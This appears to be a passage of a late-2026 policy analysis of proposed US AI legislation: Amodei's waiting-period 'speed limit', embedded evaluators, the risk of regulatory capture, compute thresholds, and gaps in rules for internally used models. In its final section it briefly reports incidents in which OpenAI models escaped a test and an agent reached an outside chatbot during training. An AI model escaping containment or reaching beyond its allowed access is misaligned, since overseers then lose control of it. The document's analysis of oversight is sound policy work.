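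Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Their Senate majority is short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and Trump could veto anything that passed. He has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

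### Amodei's plan and the waiting period

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed his own outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for frontier development. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

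Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has started giving METR researchers this access. The evaluators resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who can see problems that a company might leave out of a written report. But resident inspectors work for an agency that can shut the plant, while METR needs Anthropic's permission to be there. The SAFE draft would remove this weakness by using government evaluators.

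The speed limit is the most original part of the plan. Amodei wants people to have time to study each new model before it helps build the next one, because he thinks AI may soon be able to do that work without people. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the speed limit to a reactor's control rod.

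Suppose an AI model could build its successor in 30 days, and each new model had to wait before starting on the next:

- no wait: about 12 generations a year
- 14 days: about 8
- 60 days: about 4
- 90 days: about 3

If building a successor took six months, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of new generations only from two a year to about 1.3. The rule therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is when people most need the time. Its effect would be smaller than these figures suggest, because developers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. It also would not limit how much more capable each generation was than the last.

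Lorica considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for research. Ordinary customers may never discover what a model would do with access to a laboratory's training systems, and releasing a dangerous model to the public could itself cause an accident.

Anthropic has adopted a milder version of the rule. When a model advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, but exempts safety research. It also postponed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

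Outsiders have little way to confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic's investor prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A waiting period needs an inspector because, unlike a control rod, it depends on people being honest. Embedded evaluators could check the 14-day rule if they had access to records of what each model was doing.

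### Capture, lost innovation and outdated rules

Critics of these plans fear that the largest companies would use them to keep out competitors. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that compulsory testing, which OpenAI supports, would favour rich companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. A shortage of inspectors could have the same effect, since a small company might run out of money while waiting for an inspection.

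The July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to prevent this. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026) explains that only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have needed continuing assessment by licensed verifiers. The Government Accountability Office would have checked every year whether there were enough verifiers. These thresholds would protect small companies, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to the danger of its models. A better rule would apply to any developer whose model passed a capability threshold, and would use public money to test smaller developers' models.

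Regulators might also abuse their power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei's essay discusses controlling AI at length but never discusses controlling the officials who could switch it off. The criticism is fair, but officials have already used a law written for other purposes to halt a model. A statute with published standards and a right of appeal would restrain them more than the present arrangement does. The July FRONTIER Act provided for official review of emergency orders and limited review by the courts.

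Trump makes nearly the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would bankrupt the AI companies. The cost of the rules does matter. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of state laws is expensive and confusing, and that a federal law should replace it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would override state law only on the safety matters that a federal law covered. Neither approach would be safe if the federal law were weaker than the state laws it replaced, which is a good reason for Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed.

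Delay is probably a bigger burden than paperwork. Amodei calls his company's six-week postponement "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a 90-day delay to a whole research programme could use up a quarter to half of the American lead. Companies could probably absorb that once, but if the delay recurred with every generation of models, the policy would depend on Chinese developers slowing down too.

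Anthropic once accepted the objection that technology will overtake the rules. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have produced a lot of pointless work. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. By June 2026 he thought the danger of cyberattacks was clear enough to justify binding rules. Turan (2026) reports Amodei's view that models should undergo technical tests as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

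Thresholds based on computing power are especially likely to go out of date. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, then after about 3.3 years a developer could match a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations using 10²⁵, and the law would not cover the new model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using such thresholds only as a first screen, along with tests of dangerous capabilities, checks for later changes to a model and a power to update the criteria. The power to update matters most, because an agency that made rules as slowly as the NRC could not keep up. But an official who can change a threshold quickly could also loosen it for a favoured company, so changes should be public and open to challenge.

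### Models used only inside companies

Most safety rules for products begin to apply when a company sells something. An AI model can do great harm before then, as OpenAI's unreleased models showed when they escaped from a test. A company may also use its most capable model privately for months to write code and design the next one. Current and proposed rules cover such models very unevenly:

- **EU:** the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, so one that only a company's staff use is largely exempt. Signatories to the code do assess models during development if they intend to release them.
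- **California:** a large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including a model that evades oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks.
- **Executive order:** a company can ask the government to assess a model under development, but the period of government access is tied to its release to trusted partners.
- **FRONTIER Act, July version:** licensed verifiers would have considered internal use when they assessed the largest developers.
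- **SAFE AI Act draft:** government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system, but it could easily miss these models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A company's newest model would usually be exempt because it wouldn't have had time to earn that much. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which might well have been exempt.

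California's law therefore gives officials some information about internal models, but no power to stop a company from using one. The SAFE draft would add that power, but a test before internal use still comes after training. OpenAI's September incident, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot, happened during a training run. Preventing a catastrophe at that stage would require a training permit, like a reactor's construction permit. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU's computing threshold. Neither the EU nor any of the three states requires permission to start training.
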